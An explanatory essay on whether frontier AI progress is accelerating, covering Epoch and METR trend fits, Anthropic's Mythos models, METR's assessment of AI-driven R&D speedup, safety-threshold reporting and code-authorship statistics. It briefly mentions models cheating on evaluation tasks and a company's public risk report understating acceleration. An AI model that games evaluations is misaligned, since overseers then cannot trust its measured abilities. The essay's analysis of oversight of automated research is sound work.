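Epoch found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics had sped up, rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The pair of separate lines was the best predictor across the three. Reasoning models started above where the older line would have been, and then improved two to three times as fast. Grace noticed the same combination of a jump and a break in the history of other technologies.

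The evidence for an acceleration is better than the evidence for its exact shape. On each measure taken alone, several of the steadily accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines. Epoch tested whether the ranking changed when it removed one model at a time or a tenth of the data at a time. The general finding of an acceleration held for all four ways of preparing the data, but no single growth rate stood out. The data do not yet rule out either the two lines or the exponential. The two lines imply that the present pace will continue until something new changes it, while the exponential implies that the pace will keep rising.

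The two lines also benefit from hindsight. Epoch's test hides later scores from each curve, but the people who chose to separate reasoning models already knew how much those models had mattered. Nobody fitting trends in June 2024 would have thought to separate them. The success of the two lines is good evidence about what happened in late 2024, but it does not show when the next such change will come.

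The label also doesn't identify the cause. Around the same time, developers began to let models use more computing power while answering and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. These changes came within a few months of each other, so a fit to release dates can't separate their effects.

WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for restricted conditions like WeirdML's. It also points out that the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

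If the first explanation is right, the acceleration may be narrower than the other three results imply. Those results come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning works well. They also cover many of the same models, and the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks, so the three results do not independently confirm the acceleration.

### Find where the line bends

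Ho and colleagues had already used a simpler test to look for a break in the data behind the ECI. They fitted two connected lines to the abilities of frontier models and estimated from the data that the lines met in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year on their original scale before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. A single line through the whole period gives 0.55 units a year, which describes neither period well.

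Ho and colleagues had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the pace at least doubled, so this one narrowly failed their test. The test's error rate matters more than this near miss. They ran the test on artificial data in which they knew the right answer. With moderate noise, it detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months, but on data with no acceleration it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

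Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress doubled during some period, and that the test detects 90% of real doublings. In 100 such periods, it would flag 18 of the 20 real accelerations and about 30 of the 80 periods without one. An alarm would raise the probability of a real acceleration from 20% to only 37%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. The evidence for a break in 2024 is stronger than a single alarm because growth in time horizons sped up by a similar factor, and because Epoch's later study used a different method.

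The April 2024 break is still puzzling, since the first reasoning model did not appear until September. The fit may place the break earlier than September because its two lines must meet, so it cannot represent a sudden jump.

### Measure the jump

On 20 June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ECI record stood at 130.0. On 12 September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the record reached 136.6. To measure this jump the way AI Impacts does, we need to know how fast the record had been rising before it.

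That pace follows from the slopes that Ho and colleagues found. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, while Epoch gives the same two models 130 and 150 on the ECI. So 0.84 units on their scale equals about 20 ECI points, and one unit equals about 24. The earlier slope of 0.352 units a year equals 8.4 ECI points a year, and the later slope equals 16.4.

At about 8 points a year, the record would have risen 1.8 points in the 84 days between the two releases. It rose 6.6 points, 4.8 more than expected from the trend. At the old rate, those extra points would have taken 0.6 years, or about seven months. In September 2024, the record therefore reached a level that the old trend would not have reached until April 2025.

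This figure is approximate, since an error of one point in either score changes it by a month and a half. Wrongly using a later pace of 14 points a year as the baseline would reduce it to less than three months. On the original scale, the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, one of the September models, was 0.35 units, which makes the jump about nine months.

At 8 points a year, AI Impacts' ten-year threshold would require an excess of 80 points, four times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. None of these answers comes near that. The first reasoning models were a jump by the definition used here, but the jump was small.

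Even so, it could account for the early bend. If the pace doubled from 8 to 16 points a year in September 2024 and the level also jumped by 4.8 points, the new line, extended backwards, would cross the old one about seven months earlier, in February. A fit that forces the two lines to meet would therefore tend to place the bend somewhere between February and September. A real acceleration in the spring is also possible, and there are too few models from those months to tell which explanation is right.

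The faster pace has added more than the jump. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that Epoch has measured growth of 14 points a year since late 2024. Over two years, growing by 14 points a year instead of 8 adds 12 points, two and a half times as much as the jump.

According to the same article, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This is slightly above Epoch's figure and about equal to the later slope in Ho and colleagues' paper, so it is weak evidence for a second acceleration across the industry. Some narrower measures do suggest one, including the compute multiplier in *TasteVal* and Anthropic's own index, the AECI.

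Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, which allows a rough check of the ECI trend against time horizons. At 8.4 points a year, a doubling would take seven months, and at 14 points a year, a little over four. These are close to METR's doubling times before and after 2024, although METR's figures are for 50% success. The two measures therefore show a fairly similar speedup, at least for the kinds of task that both cover.

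### Could progress be about to level off?

A series that has accelerated can still be approaching a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit this possibility about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which steepens until its midpoint and then flattens, to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had considered this shape and placed the midpoint far in the future, but Ge and colleagues estimated it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

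Their second model gives a reason to expect such a curve. It treats a model's time horizon as a product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here *base* is the quality of the underlying language model, *reasoning* is the quality of its reasoning training, and the two constants set how much each contributes. Each part follows its own S-shaped curve over time. Because the parts multiply, a new one can take over just as an old one runs out, and the total can look exponential throughout. In this invented example, each part eventually makes the horizon 16 times as long:

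| Year | Gain from the base model | Gain from reasoning | Total gain | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.0× |
| 2 | 12 | 1.3 | 15.6 | 3.9× |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 60 | 3.8× |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 192 | 3.2× |
| 5 | 16 | 15 | 240 | 1.3× |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 1.1× |

Up to year 3, this series looks almost perfectly exponential. Two years later growth has nearly stopped, which would have been hard to predict from the total alone. When Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part model to METR's data, they got a midpoint of November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

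The single S-curve fits the time horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, but the comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable. On the raw scale, a ten-minute error counts equally for a model with a three-hour horizon and one with a horizon of a few seconds, so the early years have almost no influence.

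Newer models provide a better test. In tdo's list of METR's results, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4, from July, has one of 1 hour 50 minutes. The curve must have been at around 100 minutes at its midpoint in June. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its midpoint height, which puts the ceiling at a little over three hours. METR has since moved to a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours. A similar adjustment would raise the ceiling to between four and five hours.

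Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026 if its horizon was 12 hours, and came close even at the bottom of METR's range. Later models have gone well beyond it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in the spring, and by November METR's results indicated a horizon of roughly a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5's horizon was three hours in August 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would have given about 11 hours by September 2026, when Astra came out, and doubling every four months would have given about 29. The four-month exponential came much closer to Astra's result than the S-curve did.

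The two-part model is harder to reject because it puts the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026, so any slowdown would only now be starting. Ge and colleagues also say they are not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They aimed to show that existing forecasts are fragile, and the failure of one fitted ceiling doesn't refute that. Well before its midpoint, an S-curve with a ceiling of one week looks almost the same as one with a ceiling of one year. Anyone who extends the present trend for several years assumes that developers will keep finding new sources of improvement as the old ones run out.

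### Why the longest tasks are hard to measure

METR's estimates are also less precise for recent models than for earlier ones. The method needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, so that the model's horizon falls between them. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon. David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

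Suppose the ten longest tasks in a suite each take 16 hours. With the slope METR typically finds, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve five of them on average. One with a 32-hour horizon would solve between six and seven, and one with a 64-hour horizon between seven and eight. Chance can easily change the count by one or two, so it would be hard to tell the first model from the third, even though their horizons differ by a factor of four.

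The same tasks stay useful for longer when the horizon is measured at a higher success rate. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's task suite only at the 50% level and was well short of it at 80%. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours. Marcus adds that the model was close to the existing trend on the ECI, which covers more subjects. Both points weaken the claim that Mythos was a sudden leap, though the 80% figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve that METR assumes.

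METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports updated time horizons and a new capability index, the MCI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. The working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, by way of The Information. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats it with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

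The difference between 3.6 months and the earlier four is not good evidence of a further break. Over two years, a four-month doubling time produces six doublings. If METR overestimated the last model's horizon by a factor of two, which is a normal error for its estimates, an analyst would count seven doublings and report a doubling time of 3.4 months.

Longer tasks are harder to time and score. Timing three experts on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and a useful suite needs many such tasks. METR's new suite relies on estimates of how long people would need for its longest tasks, so any error in those estimates carries over to the horizon. Testers also have to decide how to score runs in which a model cheats. And many long jobs have no right answer that a computer can check, so a suite of only checkable tasks will leave out a growing share of what people do over a week or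 a month.

METR therefore included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work like this, so the results fit Epoch's suspicion that the acceleration has been strongest where answers are easy to check. But two tasks are a small sample, and all-or-nothing scoring may hide steady improvement in designing evaluations.

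Another approach is to follow the success rate on real tasks of a fixed length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on its own researchers' work, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March.

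These figures also give a rough estimate of the doubling time. The odds of success on the longer tasks were half those on the shorter ones in March and about two-thirds in October. Between the two months, the odds rose by a factor of nearly three for the shorter tasks and more than three and a half for the longer ones. Using the average slope, that equals roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, or one every three to four months, which is close to METR's rate.

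Naam draws a different conclusion from OpenAI's data. He finds that the agents' 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict. Both results can be right, because success on short tasks may improve slowly while success on longer ones catches up. The narrowing gap between OpenAI's two groups of tasks suggests this. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers began to hand over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to choose work that suits the agents.

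## Judge a claimed jump

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored so far above the company's earlier models that some analysts called it a jump. Seven months later METR, after studying Anthropic's internal records, concluded that the company's overall rate of progress had roughly doubled, which would be a break. Most of the public evidence for both claims comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI also covers Anthropic's unreleased models.

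### Three explanations for Mythos Preview

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the size of the claimed jump in its title. If eight months of progress arrived in two, the model came six months early. The first reasoning models brought a jump of about the same size in September 2024.

If Anthropic's research had become faster, its next models would keep rising further above the old trend. But Mythos Preview also seems to have been a bigger model. Leaked information placed it in a new tier of models larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's best. A larger training run gives a one-time gain, and Forecasting AI Futures points out that progress could then fall back to a slower pace.

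A step like this can happen even when spending grows smoothly. Suppose a company's training budget grows fourfold every year, but the company introduces a larger size of model only every 18 months. Each new size can then use eight times as much computing power as the last, so ability rises in steps. The same post gives a guess of about 10²⁷ operations for training Mythos Preview, which would be in line with the industry's long-run trend but could still be above Anthropic's own trend.

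The jump may also have been smaller than it looked. Anthropic runs the tests behind its own index, and it may train its models more heavily for the skills those tests measure. Suppose a model gains 12 points in coding and 3 points in everything else. An index that gives coding half the weight would rise by 7.5 points, and one that gives it a fifth would rise by 4.8. (The real indices don't take simple averages, but the choice of tests affects them in a similar way.)

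Ramez Naam tried to avoid this problem by converting the model's score to the scale of the public ECI. Like Marcus, he puts Mythos Preview close to the public trend. The conversion is only a rough check, since Naam reportedly had a Claude model do it. Even if he is right, Mythos Preview could still have been a jump for Anthropic. A developer that is six months behind the industry's best and catches up in one release jumps six months ahead on its own trend without rising above the industry's.

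### What METR found inside Anthropic

The obvious way to choose between these explanations was to look at later models, but the public sees those late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on models that the company had not yet released.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes, so the scores are Anthropic's own.

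Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

This was more than they had expected, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, explains why. Further progress usually takes more effort than earlier progress did, and it has depended on ever more computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the newsletter thezvi. The result is a little more credible because the investigators were not trying to confirm what they already believed.

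Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores rose by about 15 points a year until 7 October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, according to *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. The new pace is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. The problem with units that Lewis raised adds to the uncertainty. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

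METR based its overall estimate of about 2 on more than the AECI, but most of the other evidence isn't public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. One of the removed tables contained forecasts of the scores of Anthropic's next models. METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A reader who accepts the overall estimate is therefore trusting METR's judgement as well as its data.

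### Step or slope

Anthropic had offered a milder explanation in its August risk report. According to 新智元, the report described the jump as a one-off step that came from new tools and new ways of running the tests. thezvi accepts that, judging by public models alone, one could argue for a single step at Mythos, with the same slope before and after.

A lasting speedup and a one-time jump are hard to tell apart at first. In an invented example, an index stands at 100 in October 2025 and has been rising by 15 points a year. In one version, the pace rises permanently to 29 points a year. In the other, the pace stays at 15, but a larger model adds 7 points once, in April.

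| Date | Score with a lasting acceleration | Score with one step | Yearly pace since October, with one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 107.3 | 103.8 | 15 |
| April 2026 | 114.5 | 114.5 | 29 |
| July 2026 | 121.8 | 118.3 | 24 |
| October 2026 | 129.0 | 122.0 | 22 |

In April the two versions give the same score and the same average pace. By July they are 3.5 points apart, a gap that ordinary errors in the scores could hide. The gap isn't large enough to see until October, and an outsider who sees each model three months late won't see it until January.

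METR didn't have to wait, because it had scores for three unreleased Anthropic models, which the company called Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

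METR then ran the same kind of test Epoch had used on its eight curves. It fitted two trends to data from models up to Claude Mythos 5, one with a lasting acceleration and one with a one-off step, and used each to predict the scores of Opus 5.5 and the three unreleased models. 新智元 reports that the acceleration trend's predictions were off by 1.9 points and the step trend's by 3.9. When METR resampled the data, the acceleration trend predicted better 81% of the time.

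Four models from one company are a small sample, and their results may not be independent. In the forum thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models. They may be different versions of the same underlying models. In that case, a lucky result in one training run would count twice.

Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Opus 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies a release) and at 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models. If a single step had caused the rise, the estimated pace should have gradually fallen as more models came out, as it does in the last column of the table, but it rose. This also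 favours a steeper slope, though the evidence is modest because the three figures share most of their data and the earliest was only a lower limit.

METR's test compared two pure cases, but the truth could be a mixture of them. When dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the scores well. The scores are hard to explain without any jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, a smaller model from the same period.

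Anthropic's smaller models have recently gained 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. If both rates held, the smaller models would soon overtake the Mythos models, so at least one rate has to change. The smaller models may be gaining faster because Anthropic trains them on the output of its larger ones, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. If so, a trend that mixes models of different sizes would overstate the lasting pace.

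Results from the unreleased models make it unlikely that the slope is unchanged, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it is 1.6 times or twice as steep as before.

### Why the industry's index can stay steady

The record score on the public ECI has kept rising at 14 to 16 points a year since late 2024, even if one of the leading developers is now improving twice as fast as before. nostalgebraist (2024) offers an explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that its author still adds to. The industry's record sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models did, and OpenAI then held the record for a while. Anthropic's models sped up only about a year later, by about the same factor, and the change is visible even in the ordinary ECI.

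Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 150 and its scores rise by 14 points a year. A rival is at 138 and has just sped up to 26 points a year. The industry's record rises by 14 points over the next year, as before. Then the rival catches up, and the record starts rising by 26 points a year. The rival's acceleration therefore shows up in the record a year after it happened.

nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic has now caught up. If so, and if its pace has really doubled, the ECI record should start climbing faster within months. If the record keeps rising at 14 to 16 points a year while Anthropic holds it, the AECI has probably exaggerated the change. The two slopes aren't directly comparable, though, because a point on the AECI may not equal a point on the ECI.

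A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10. The total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if one company's revenue starts at 10 and grows 3.5 times a year, while another's starts at 1 and grows 10 times a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third.

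METR also ran its analysis with models from all developers, and the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, and the public evidence doesn't show which is right. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The other is that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including their scores would make the estimate less accurate.

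### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to 新智元, training compute grew more slowly after October 2025 than before. This rules out the simplest version of the larger-training-run explanation, in which Anthropic's progress sped up because its training compute grew faster. A single larger model could still have caused a jump, because a company with a steady compute budget can increase model size in steps.

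METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace, or about 1.7 times if the contributions multiply rather than add. The rest would come from factors such as hiring and growth in the computing power used to run models. One employee METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

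The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher whose preferred explanation appears in the public version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the break began.

nostalgebraist suggests one such cause: large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were not yet good enough. A shared cause would explain why the two companies' breaks were similar in size, even if AI research assistants contributed to neither. METR had figures for the compute Anthropic used in each area of training, which should have shown a simple surge in reinforcement learning. But better training methods could still have arrived late without a surge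 in compute.

If the cause is a late change in training methods, Anthropic's trend should settle into a new, steady slope, as OpenAI's did. If the cause is AI doing more and more of the work, the slope should keep getting steeper as the models improve.

METR measured the acceleration against a period in which Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly, and catching up after a slow period is a smaller change than breaking from a normal trend. If Anthropic's normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, then 29 points a year is an acceleration of 1.6 times. If it was 20, the acceleration is 1.45 times.

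METR also warns that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. If these tasks make up half of what matters, and the pace of progress on the other half has not changed, then a 1.9-fold acceleration on the index is about a 1.45-fold acceleration overall. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the growth rates METR saw had recently risen again and the AECI has sometimes understated how much a new model changed real work.

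### When to declare a break

The difference between 1.9 and 2 mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, which 新智元 describes as doing two years of past progress in one. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the overall figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

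In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey.

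No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability range, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is around one half. The same evidence can be described as "not yet 2" or "about 2", though only "about 2" sounds like a reason to act.

If the overall pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by less than a factor of 2. A company could honestly report either number, so it needs to decide beforehand whether its threshold covers all causes or only AI, and whether it applies to research or to the resulting improvement in models.

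A company that wants to detect a break should also commit to the tests, the baseline period and the list of eligible models before it sees the next score. Unreleased models should count from the day most staff can use them. Otherwise the company could delay evidence of a break by delaying a release.

A company also has to choose how much evidence it needs before declaring a break. Suppose the old trend continues, and chance alone puts 16% of models at least 3 points above it. If the company declares a break after one such model, it will raise a false alarm for about one model in six. If it waits for three in a row, the chance of a false alarm for any three consecutive models falls to 0.4%, provided their deviations from the trend are independent. Anthropic's recent models may share parts of their training, which would make the true chance higher.

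But if new models arrive every two months, waiting for three of them takes half a year, and a company moving at double speed will make a year's worth of progress at the old rate in that time. It therefore makes sense to investigate and take precautions that require little effort after one surprising model, and to declare a break after several in a row.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions because the details could show other developers how to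 go faster, and he promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". The analysis would be most useful if it gave every model's score and internal date, so that outsiders could fit the trend themselves.

### Could faster research turn into a jump?

A steeper slope still represents gradual progress. Progress could become more sudden if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner. Whether that happens depends on how much AI improvements speed up research and how much harder further progress becomes.

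In a simple model, a developer takes 12 months to gain its next 30 index points, which is roughly Anthropic's recent pace. Each 30-point gain doubles the speed of research, but each also requires more research than the one before. The table shows how long each gain takes if the research required grows by a factor of 1.5, 2 or 3 each time.

| Gain | Research required grows 1.5 times | Grows 2 times | Grows 3 times |
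|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 points | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 12 months | 41 months |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 12 months | 61 months |

AI doubles the speed of research at every step in all three columns, but progress accelerates only in the one where speed grows faster than difficulty. Progress stays steady when difficulty grows as fast as speed, and slows down when difficulty grows faster. As with the neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor, the outcome depends on which side of a critical value the process is on.

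The accelerating column has no gap, but it could still look like a jump to outsiders. If the developer released one model every four months, the whole fifth gain of 30 points would arrive in a single release. On the old trend of 15 points a year, that gain would have taken two years, so the new model would seem 20 months early. Someone who had fitted an accelerating curve to the earlier gains would find it roughly on time.

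The simple model leaves out delays that could prevent an explosion. Training takes time, and researchers need time to learn to use a better model. If a developer needs at least three months to train and test each generation, and each generation brings 30 points, progress will speed up only until it reaches 120 points a year, eight times the old pace, and then continue at that rate.

Money is another limit. dprkay's Shortform estimates that OpenAI's heaviest internal users doubled their spending on AI between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Three more doublings at that rate would bring it to $60,000 a day by early December. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, it can't keep doubling for long. Any part of the recent acceleration that came from running more copies of the models will fade unless the models become much cheaper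 to run.

The evidence so far doesn't show which column Anthropic is in. Its pace rose while its training compute grew more slowly, which suggests that better research has more than made up for rising difficulty. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this and changed its mind several times during the assessment. Gains in individual productivity also don't translate directly into research speed. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

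On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would add its own delay, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. In the simple model, a gain that takes 12 months would take 4% longer, and one that takes three months would take 15% longer, so the rule would slow progress proportionally more as the loop got faster. Safety and security research is exempt, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

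## Read a report that AI writes most of the code

Most of Anthropic's records are closed to outsiders, so the public learns about AI's role in building software largely from statements by engineers and executives. Since late 2025, many of them have reported that AI writes most or all of their code. Other counts put AI's share at 30% or less. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people counted.

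### What engineers and companies have reported

Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla and former researcher at OpenAI, publicly changed his mind about AI agents. In October 2025 he told an interviewer that they "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in November he did about 80% of his coding by hand and left 20% to agents, and that by December the proportions had reversed. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades of programming.

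Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, went further in January 2026. He wrote that AI had produced all of his code for more than two months, without even small edits by hand, and that he had submitted 49 pull requests in two days. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name "roon" also said that AI writes 100% of his code. Both statements appear in a Fortune article, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). In February, Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said on an earnings call that the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December, according to *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026).

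Companies have given lower figures for their whole staff. Google put AI's share of its new code at about 25% in October 2024, then later at 50% and 75%. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

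These figures help test Dario Amodei's well-known forecast, made in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Many people took him to mean the whole industry, and in that sense he was wrong. A study in *Science*, published four months after his deadline, estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers put on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and a smaller share in other countries. Amodei said in October 2025 that the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. But in January Anthropic's spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90%, and the figure for merged code in May was still only "more than 80%". Whether he was right even about his own company depends on what counts as code.

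### What the percentage counts

Cherny said in January that "pretty much 100%" of code across Anthropic was AI-generated, which doesn't match the spokesperson's range. The Decoder later reported Anthropic's May figure as over 90% in a headline and over 80% in the article. Both May figures can be right, because the higher one includes scripts and experimental code that engineers never merge. Engineers use many such scripts once and then delete them, and agents are very good at writing them.

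Lines of code are the most common unit, and counting them tends to inflate AI's share. Karpathy complained that agents sometimes write 1,000 lines for a job that needs 100. If an engineer also writes 400 lines by hand, AI's share is 71% with the long version and 20% with the short one. Other counts use commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests, so a one-line fix counts as much as a new feature.

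The share of code attributed to AI can also include autocomplete. An engineer who types half a line and accepts a suggestion for the rest has used AI, but she has not handed over any work. Google gave its 25% figure before coding agents were in wide use, so much of it was probably autocomplete. The later rise to 75% may reflect both more AI-written code and a shift from autocomplete to agents.

In the following invented example, a team merges 20 pull requests in a week, with 10,000 lines in total:

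| Work | Pull requests | Lines | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting old tests to a new format | 1 | 6,000 | An agent, with no corrections |
| Small features | 5 | 1,500 | An agent, which engineers had to correct |
| Bug fixes | 10 | 1,000 | Engineers, who accepted 400 lines of autocomplete |
| Redesigning the payment system | 4 | 1,500 | Engineers, by hand |

The team's manager could report any of these shares:

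| Definition | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Merged lines that AI produced, with autocomplete | 79% |
| Pull requests that an agent wrote | 30% |
| Pull requests that an agent finished without correction | 5% |

Most of the first figure comes from the dull job of converting tests. Without those tests, AI's share of lines falls from 79% to 48%. None of the three shares measures how the engineers spent their time, and they might have spent most of it on the payment system.

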